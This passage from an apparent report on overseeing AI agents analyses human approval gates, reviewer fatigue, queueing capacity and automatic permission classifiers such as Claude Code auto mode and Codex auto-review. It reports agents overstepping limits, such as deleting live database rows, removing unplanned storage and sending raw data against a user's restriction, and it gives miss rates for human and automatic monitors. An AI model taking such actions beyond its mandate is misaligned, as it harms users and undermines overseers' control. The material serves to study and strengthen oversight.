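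The system's wrong advice still misled people, cutting their accuracy from its starting level by 44% with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants' certainty made a larger difference. Those who had only been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, while those who had felt sure did so 6.7% of the time.

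At every time limit, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* found the same pattern in a simulated search of medical images. A highly reliable aid cancelled the harm from time pressure, but participants searched less with it and still detected targets less well than the aid alone would have.

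Such results are not enough reason to remove the reviewer. Average accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but one kind can do much more harm than the other. In the restart example, stopping one wrong restart makes up for twenty needless refusals. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if they catch enough of the more harmful errors.

There is less evidence about emergency clinicians. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated trauma cases needed life-saving interventions, such as a blood transfusion. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions. The AI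 support did not slow the clinicians down. Some used the recommendations as a check, while others thought they lacked nuance and could bias a decision. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show how many more errors the clinicians would have caught with more time.

### Why the results disagree

The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools is mixed. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that their participants depended more on the aid with five seconds than with ten. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed an AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless describes the evidence for the effect as robust, and its experiment depends on the effect being real. Programmers had either one hour or four to build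 a web application with AI tools, with 20 people in each group, and the researchers expected a valid measure of reliance to give higher scores to the one-hour group.

Much of the conflict comes from whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Cao and colleagues had participants answer first and then consider the AI's suggestion, and varied the time for each phase separately. With little time for the second phase, people tended to stay with their first answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the AI's answer came first, and more time made it easier for people to move away from it. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both results occur because people under pressure tend to keep whatever answer they already have.

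At an approval gate, reviewers normally see the agent's proposal first, so a hurried reviewer will tend to leave it as it is. Asking reviewers to write down what they would do before they see the proposal may help, but it takes time. In the alien experiment, participants under time pressure who answered before seeing the machine's advice took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. Answering first also does not fully protect reviewers, since the people matching faces did so and the system's errors still misled many of them.

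The quality of the advice also matters. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time, while participants working alone were right 88.3% of the time, so they had little reason to rely on it when hurried. Rieger and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result, and add that earlier studies that found more reliance used much tighter time limits.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reliance, because a person can make the same mistake as an AI without following its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors' first diagnoses matched an AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers studying automation bias need that comparison, but a company checking an approval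 gate mainly needs to know how often reviewers catch errors, because a missed error does the same damage whether the reviewer trusted the agent or was simply wrong.

### Deadlines, workload and habit

People often use "time pressure" for three different problems. A short deadline limits the time for a single decision. A heavy workload makes several decisions compete for the same person's attention, even if none is urgent. Reviewing many similar requests can create a habit that weakens checking even when there is plenty of time, and this habit is one source of approval fatigue. A longer deadline would help with the first problem but do little about habit.

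Most of these experiments test short deadlines, and none isolates workload by changing the number of tasks while keeping the time for each one fixed. Rosbach and colleagues used a countdown for each image, but point out that the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases. The luggage experiment also limited the time for each case. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look, but not how long they could take to answer. Cao and colleagues divided the deadline into two parts. The alien experiment combined a deadline with some workload, because the clocks also showed people how little time they had left for the remaining patients.

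None of them tests the habit of approving, either. Swaroop and colleagues found a habit of hurrying in an earlier experiment. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, and once they had worked against the clock, they stayed fast after it disappeared. This may be why the clock made little difference to how much bad advice they accepted. It also suggests that reviewers may keep checking too quickly for a while after an emergency has passed.

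The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Their time limits ran from two seconds to about a minute, whereas checking an agent's proposal can take minutes or hours. Even passport officers have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, according to Hua and colleagues, which is much longer than the laboratory limits for matching faces. Participants also lost nothing by agreeing with a machine that was wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that face-matching performance fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong, and suggests that the lack of consequences may have made people more willing to agree with it.

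### Measuring the curve for one's own reviewers

A company can draw the curve for its own reviewers by testing them on old proposals. Each test should cover one kind of decision, such as server restarts, and use proposals for which the company knows the right answer, either from what happened afterwards or from a careful expert review without a time limit. Past mistakes make the best test cases, but there are rarely enough of them. Engineers can create more bad proposals by altering good ones, such as by changing the server's name or choosing a moment when the server is still saving orders. The test also needs good proposals so that it can measure false alarms.

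The precision of the measured detection rate depends on how many wrong proposals the test includes. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, a test needs 2,000 proposals at each time limit to include 100 wrong ones. Most companies will therefore have to make errors more common in the test than they are in practice. They should then treat the measured rate as optimistic and check it later by planting errors among real requests.

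Reviewers should first work without a time limit to show how long they take. The company can then choose several limits, from much shorter than this to somewhat longer. Some researchers give everyone the same limits, while others adjust them to each person's untimed speed. Using the same limits for everyone suits an approval gate better, because an outage costs the same whoever is on duty. The company should either give different limits to different groups or leave a gap of some weeks between sessions, as Rosbach and colleagues did, so that habits formed under one limit do not carry over to the next. No reviewer should see the same case twice.

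The test should use the real approval screen and let reviewers open the logs and other records they normally use. The company should count unanswered requests separately, since counting them as approvals or refusals would distort the results. It can then plot the detection rate and the false-alarm rate against the time allowed. If both rates rise together, reviewers may only be refusing more proposals, without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

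The invented results below use the error rate and costs of the restart example. The last two columns use the earlier formula for the time available, which leaves out the cost of false alarms.

| Review time allowed | Detection rate | Time available | Time left for the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 72% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
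| 5 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 84% | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds |

The company should decide on the lowest acceptable detection rate before it sees the results. If it requires 80%, the shortest acceptable review time is five minutes. If it has no fixed minimum, it can compare the savings from another minute of checking with its cost. Each extra percentage point of detection saves £5 per proposal on average, so another minute, which costs £40, is worthwhile only if it adds at least eight points. The third minute adds twelve points, but the fourth and fifth add only four each. Three minutes is therefore the most cost-effective of these limits, and it also leaves the most time to find a reviewer.

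The same method gives very different results for other tasks. Reviewers can check the database deletion until the curve levels off, but only the first two minutes of the curve matter for the account lock.

Review time can also vary between cases of the same kind. *Deciding Fast and Slow* proposes allocating people's time according to the AI's confidence. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because otherwise its most confident mistakes may get the least checking. As with grading, it is safer to base review time on facts that the harness can verify.

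An average curve can hide large differences between reviewers. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group's accuracy was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other participants gained little from answering first. A company with enough test cases should therefore look at each reviewer's results separately, because the detection rate on a given night depends on who is on call.

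## How many requests a reviewer can answer in time

A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request can still answer late, because requests arrive while they are busy with earlier ones. A company that has measured its reviewers' speed and accuracy therefore also has to work out how many requests to send them.

### One reviewer and one queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for this. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of $a$ an hour. One reviewer answers them in order and can finish $s$ an hour on average. As long as $s$ is greater than $a$, the chance that a request gets its answer within a time $T$ is

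$$P(\text{answer within } T) = 1 - e^{-(s-a)T}$$

The time runs from the request's arrival to the answer, so it includes both the wait in the queue and the review. Suppose a reviewer can finish 30 requests an hour and 20 arrive each hour. The chance of an answer within five minutes, a twelfth of an hour, is then $1 - e^{-(30-20)/12}$, or 57%. The table gives the results for the same reviewer at other arrival rates.

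| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Answered within 30 seconds | Within 5 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 15% | 81% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 8% | 57% | 92% |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 4% | 34% | 71% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 1% | 8% | 22% |

Halving the arrivals from 20 to 10 an hour raises the share of requests answered within five minutes from 57% to 81%. With no queue, it would be 92%, so most of the late answers at 20 an hour come from waiting. At that rate the reviewer is still idle a third of the time, but only when no requests are waiting, and cannot save that time for busier periods.

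A company can also turn the formula round to find how many requests one reviewer should receive. If it wants a share $P$ of answers within $T$, the limit is

$$a = s - \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-P)\right)}{T}$$

To answer 95% of restart requests within ten minutes, a reviewer who can finish 30 an hour should receive no more than 12.

The queue also affects how long each review should take. In the invented test results for server restarts, three minutes was the most cost-effective review time, but that calculation ignored other requests. The next table treats the review times as averages and assumes wrong proposals take no longer to check than good ones. Its last two columns show the share of wrong restarts that the reviewer catches in time.

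| Average review | Detection rate | Time available | Caught in time, 6 requests an hour | Caught in time, 12 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40% | 5 minutes | 40% | 39% |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 57% | 54% |
| 3 minutes | 72% | 9 minutes | 63% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes | 51% | The backlog keeps growing |

Three minutes is still best at six requests an hour, but two minutes is better at twelve. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, find the same tendency in a more general model of people reviewing AI output. When the queue is congested, it is rational for reviewers to leave more low- and medium-risk work unchecked and spend less time on the rest. They note that scrutiny then falls when it matters most. A company that has set a minimum detection rate should therefore treat a long queue as a sign that it needs more capacity, because otherwise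 reviewers may shorten their checks without telling anyone.

### How real queues differ

The model makes several assumptions, none of which holds in real queues. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the reviewer is always there, always works at the same speed and never changes the order of requests.

Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula that allows for any spread of review times. The average wait before a review starts is

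$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times m$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, $m$ is the average review time, and $c$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. With 20 two-minute reviews an hour, the simple model has $c = 1$ and gives an average wait of four minutes. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be two minutes. If nine reviews in ten took one minute and the tenth took eleven, the average review would still take two minutes, but the average wait would be six and a half minutes because a few difficult requests can delay many easy ones.

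Mistakes can also add to the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, errors that the reviewer misses come back to the same team as repair work. In the restart example, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each request approves a wrong proposal in one request out of 50. If repairing the damage takes the reviewer 30 minutes each time, they are busy 87% of the time instead of 67%, and the average wait rises from four minutes to about 35. This weakens the case for short reviews in a small team, where the person who approves a restart may also have to repair the damage.

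Requests that arrive in a burst wait longer on average than the same number spread over an hour. If a break-in sets off 20 requests at once, a reviewer who takes two minutes over each will answer two within five minutes and the last after 40. In the first example, which had the same hourly total, the reviewer answered 57% within five minutes. A company should therefore test its capacity against the busiest ten minutes it can foresee as well as an ordinary hour.

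A reviewer's absence also delays requests that arrive after the reviewer returns. If requests arrive at 20 an hour and the reviewer leaves for 15 minutes, five build up. The reviewer can clear only ten more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes another half hour to clear.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have asked how many robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base their answer on two times. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the person then needs to get it going again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others, so the number of robots, which they call fan-out, is

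$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The same calculation applies to software agents running in parallel. If each coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs a person, and each interaction takes five minutes, one person can supervise $20/5 + 1 = 5$ agents.

That is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes that the agents never need help at the same moment. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies which found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Three of these coding agents would keep their supervisor busy 60% of the time and four would do so 80% of the time, so three is a safer number.

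Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, especially when the robots differ in what they can do. Someone who switches from a database agent to a billing agent has to recall what each was doing and is allowed to do. Adding a sixth agent may therefore lengthen the interactions with the other five.

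Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. With $WT$ for both kinds of waiting, fan-out becomes

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them pilots or military personnel, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. They had to redirect drones when plans changed and, with most versions of the software, give the commands to arm and fire. An interaction took 82 seconds on average. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

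The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which one is best, but it suggests that a dashboard meant to help a supervisor can also distract them.

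If each of the five coding agents waited an average of five minutes before the supervisor attended to it, the limit would fall from five agents to $20/(5+5) + 1 = 3$. An approval gate can cut the unnoticed part of this wait by alerting the reviewer, but an agent that does the wrong thing without signalling uncertainty may never reach a gate. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. For oversight, neglect time should therefore be how long an agent can run before an unnoticed mistake could cause serious harm, which may be much shorter than the time before it asks for help.

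### When referring more makes oversight worse

The queue and fan-out formulas assume that a reviewer performs as well on the hundredth check of the day as on the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and finds that referring every action to this reviewer lets more danger through than referring only some.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. Actions below a chosen score ran without review, and the others went to a simulated reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, this reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

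$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

The reviewer catches everything for the first $C$ reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity $C$ of 25, it reaches 20% after 65 reviews in total, just over halfway through the 125 actions.

Turan counted a dangerous action as let through if it ran without review or if the tired reviewer missed it. The table shows the share of dangerous actions let through both at the safest referral rate and when the reviewer received everything.

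| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when referring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without fatigue, the best policy for the same actions was to refer almost all of them to the reviewer, because Turan penalized letting an action that should be blocked run 50 times as heavily as making a needless request. Fatigue changes this result because each routine request leaves the reviewer less able to catch a dangerous action later.

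The fatigue curve is an assumption, and no human reviewers took part. Turan presents the result as a consequence of the model and a reason to study real people. The shape of the result matters more than the percentages, which come from an unusually dangerous set of actions. Two thirds of the actions count as dangerous, including those that only need approval, some of which a careful reviewer might rightly allow. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

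The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest first, adding low-risk requests at the end of the day would not affect the earlier checks. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer would catch 20% of the danger in those extra requests, so with this ordering, referring more actions would never make the day's results worse. The ordering works only for requests that can wait until the reviewer has seen the whole set, and real reviewers might still be tired the next morning.

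Turan credits the idea to earlier research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases an AI should decide and which it should pass to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a method that counts the cases a person has already handled. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines. FALCON chooses who decides based on the current case and the person's workload so far, so it may send a hard case to a fresh person but leave a similar one to the AI later. It learns by trial and error to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the person's share of cases within set limits.

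Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, and it was more accurate overall than methods that assume constant human performance. On one set, with people who tired quickly and in a pattern new to the system, it scored 71.7 on a 100-point measure of accuracy across different divisions of work, while the best competing method scored 67.5. When people hardly tired, sharing the work had no clear advantage over leaving it all to them or all to the AI. The people were simulated here too, although another test used a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, whose detection of abnormalities fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

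FALCON's results do not transfer directly to an approval gate. When FALCON spares a tired person, the AI classifies the image instead and may well be right, but in Turan's model a dangerous action that skips review always gets through. Sparing the reviewer is a better choice if some other check, such as a limit on what the action can change, still applies to unreviewed actions.

The second method Turan cites is DeCCaF, from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). It sets a fixed limit on each reviewer's workload and does not model fatigue. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge each case correctly, weighs missed fraud and false alarms differently, and assigns cases in batches so that nobody exceeds their limit. The company can change the limits for each batch as reviewers start and finish their shifts.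 Each batch needs to cover a short period, because a monthly limit would still allow far too many cases on one day.

In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios but not clearly better than random assignment in the sixth. Alves and colleagues warn that such a system could give the best analyst all the hardest cases, making that person's record look worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that analysts can be compared fairly.

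### What to do when capacity falls short

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that limiting how many requests each reviewer handles protects the quality of review but does not stop the backlog from growing. The time a request waits is roughly the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If 40 requests are waiting and the reviewer answers 20 an hour, a request joining the back of the queue will wait about two hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes thresholds for reviewer capacity that trigger responses such as delaying agents, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers.

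Sending reviewers fewer requests is often the easiest way to help them answer in time. The harness can merge duplicates, let a reviewer approve a whole plan at once, and stop asking about actions that are harmless or easy to undo. Merging requests saves time only if the reviewer can check the merged request faster than the separate ones. Ten deletions combined into one request still need ten checks if each affects a different database.

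Adding a second reviewer can help more than the doubled capacity suggests if both reviewers share one queue. When 20 requests arrive an hour and each reviewer can finish 30 an hour, two reviewers with separate queues answer 81% of requests within five minutes if the requests are split between them at random. With a shared queue, they answer 89% in that time, and the average wait before a review falls from one minute to 15 seconds, because no request waits for one reviewer while the other is free. This works only if both can judge every request. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore measure capacity by the scarcest group of reviewers, who may be a few senior specialists, rather than by the size of the whole team.

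Putting urgent requests first helps when other requests can wait. Suppose that five of the 20 requests an hour are urgent and that a single reviewer takes these next after finishing the current review. The average wait before review falls from four minutes to 1.6 for urgent requests and rises to 4.8 for the rest. The harness can also order requests by the latest time a review can start and still finish in time. A restart with six minutes left would then come before a database deletion with 29 days left. A request whose time has run out should leave the queue for its preset fallback so that the reviewer does not spend time on it. If a reviewer receives more work than they can finish, some requests will still be late in any order. Prioritizing also does not help with the account lock, where the review alone takes longer than the time available.

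The company can also slow the agents down. A simple way is to allow each agent only one unanswered request at a time, so that five agents can never put more than five requests in the queue. Agents then produce new requests only as fast as people answer the old ones. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot makes it safe to ignore for longer, but the robot also gets less done. For a software agent that is tidying old files, the lost speed may hardly matter. The same limit would be dangerous for an agent responding to a break-in, because the intruder could continue while the agent waited for an answer.

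## Which actions should wait for approval

Every approval request takes a reviewer's time and attention, so a company should hold an action for approval only if two conditions are met. The wait in the queue and the review must together fit within the time available, and the loss that the review prevents must outweigh the delay and the reviewer's effort.

### What a gate saves and what it costs

A gate takes up the reviewer's time, delays the action and sometimes stops an action that should have gone ahead. Averaged over many requests, it is worth having if

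$$p\,d\,L > w\,r + c\,(q + r) + (1-p)\,f\,F$$

The earlier symbols keep their meanings, $w$ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. The left side is the expected loss prevented, and the right side is the total cost of the reviewer's time, delay and wrong refusals.

Suppose 1% of a coding agent's requests would each cause a loss of \$20,000, and the costs on the right add up to \$40 a request. A reviewer who stops 60% of the bad actions saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 20,000 = \$120 a request, three times what the gate costs. A reviewer who stops 13.6% saves only \$27, so the company loses about \$13 a request. The gate breaks even when the reviewer stops 20% of the bad actions.

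An action that fails this test may still be unsafe to run unchecked. Without the gate, the company expects to lose \$200 a request, so it needs a better check or a tighter limit on what the agent can do.

The cost test includes delay, so if a gate passes it on average, there is usually enough time for its reviews on average. Individual requests can still arrive when the only reviewer is asleep. A company can therefore run the cost test once for each type of action, but the harness should compare the expected wait with the time available for every request. Most of the figures come from accounts and incident records. The detection rate is harder to get because someone has to test the reviewers.

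### How often people stop a dangerous command

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on most subscription plans. Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask a person to approve each command with an automatic check. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

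The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 (89.6%). A person clicking through prompts would therefore have added almost nothing to the automatic check.

The testers' detection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

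Anthropic's usage records support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though the high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands are safe. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

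Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. It then used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

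### How much weight the figures can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company depends on the server. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the testers who saw 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

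The session data are weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Flagged sessions are not typical, and the flags may work differently in the two modes. For example, if a blocked command is enough to get a session flagged, auto mode would collect more harmless flagged sessions, and its share of harmful sessions would look lower. The grading model could also make mistakes.

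Neither comparison varied how long people had to answer. They are evidence about large numbers of requests and the habit of approving, and a deadline would have an additional effect.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. The day after it was published, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

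Other studies have found higher detection rates among people who saw bad requests more often. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

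| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests among those shown | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single commands | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect of the steps so far | 6 in 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |

Signal detection theory predicts this pattern, but the studies also differ in their participants, screens and tasks, so the table does not isolate the effect of how common bad requests are. In Yan's study, automatic review did no better than people, letting through about 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% when people had to approve every action.

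Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be as careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way, so warning reviewers about the danger may not be enough.

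### How an automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways to handle an agent's action. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review and reverse them later. All other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

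The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines that action again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

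The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

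When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for asking a user, it stops instead. This rule catches an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier blocks, but dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't count towards the limit.

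OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to go outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, and the coding agent found a safer route after four of the seven refusals. That left people with three questions to answer instead of 720. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex stops the current piece of work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

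OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, close to auto mode's 89%. Trębacz and colleagues did not report how people would have done on the same cases, so their figures are better evidence that the reviewer reduces interruptions than that it judges better than people do. They also warn that the reviewer offers no guarantees and should not be relied on to catch a model that is hiding its intentions.

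### Where automatic checks fail

Outside tests have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code, running an older model, 128 ambiguous operations tasks. For example, a user might ask it to restart an unhealthy service when similar services nearby were off limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because many were file edits, which never reach the classifier. But the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues stress that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

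It may also be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection, gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. When both checks used the same models, 14.8% of 682 risky tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 10.0% under Caper.

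In one case, a user asked an agent to update a database with a standard command that, in this project, also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. Caper's approval step took a median of 3.2 seconds, which would be fast enough for many actions that leave no time for human review. But Caper cannot safely try out every action, because a sandbox cannot take back a message that has reached an outside service.

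Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. The people who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas an engineer who reviews three production changes a week can open the logs and take an hour over each. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for that kind of review, so its advice is reasonable but untested.

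*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own collection of customer stories, quotes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns auto mode off for production work and verifies each step by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous deletion commands outright, so neither a person nor a classifier can approve them by mistake.

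### Single actions or whole plans

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions. Many rejections probably mean that the user wants the work done differently, so the difference is not a measure of how much better users are at finding danger in plans. In the developer survey, 65% of respondents said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who step in because it is about to run a risky command. A plan is a good place to catch a misunderstanding because the user can correct it before the agent acts.

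Approving plans also reduces the number of requests. Suppose a task takes 20 actions, each with the earlier 1% chance of a \$20,000 loss, for a total expected loss of \$4,000. Suppose also that half of this expected loss comes from problems visible in the plan, and that a careful review costs \$100.

| Gate | Detection rate | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of the plan | 60% of what the plan shows | \$1,200 | \$100 | \$1,100 |
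| 20 reviews of single actions, all careful | 60% | \$2,400 | \$800 | \$1,600 |
| 20 reviews of single actions, by habit | 13.6% | \$544 | \$800 | –\$256 |

Checking every action is best if the reviewer stays careful throughout, but the plan is the better choice if repetition wears the reviewer down.

A plan can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. "Remove unused storage" does not specify which volumes the agent will remove, and an agent that meets an obstacle may do something nobody planned, as the one on Railway did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that current methods for reducing prompts either let the agent do more without asking or depend on a correctly configured safeguard elsewhere. For a plan, that safeguard is a harness that compares each action with the approved plan and stops the agent when they differ.

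Reviewers can also misjudge single actions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and the file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Reviewers can judge this request only if they know the original restriction and where the file came from.

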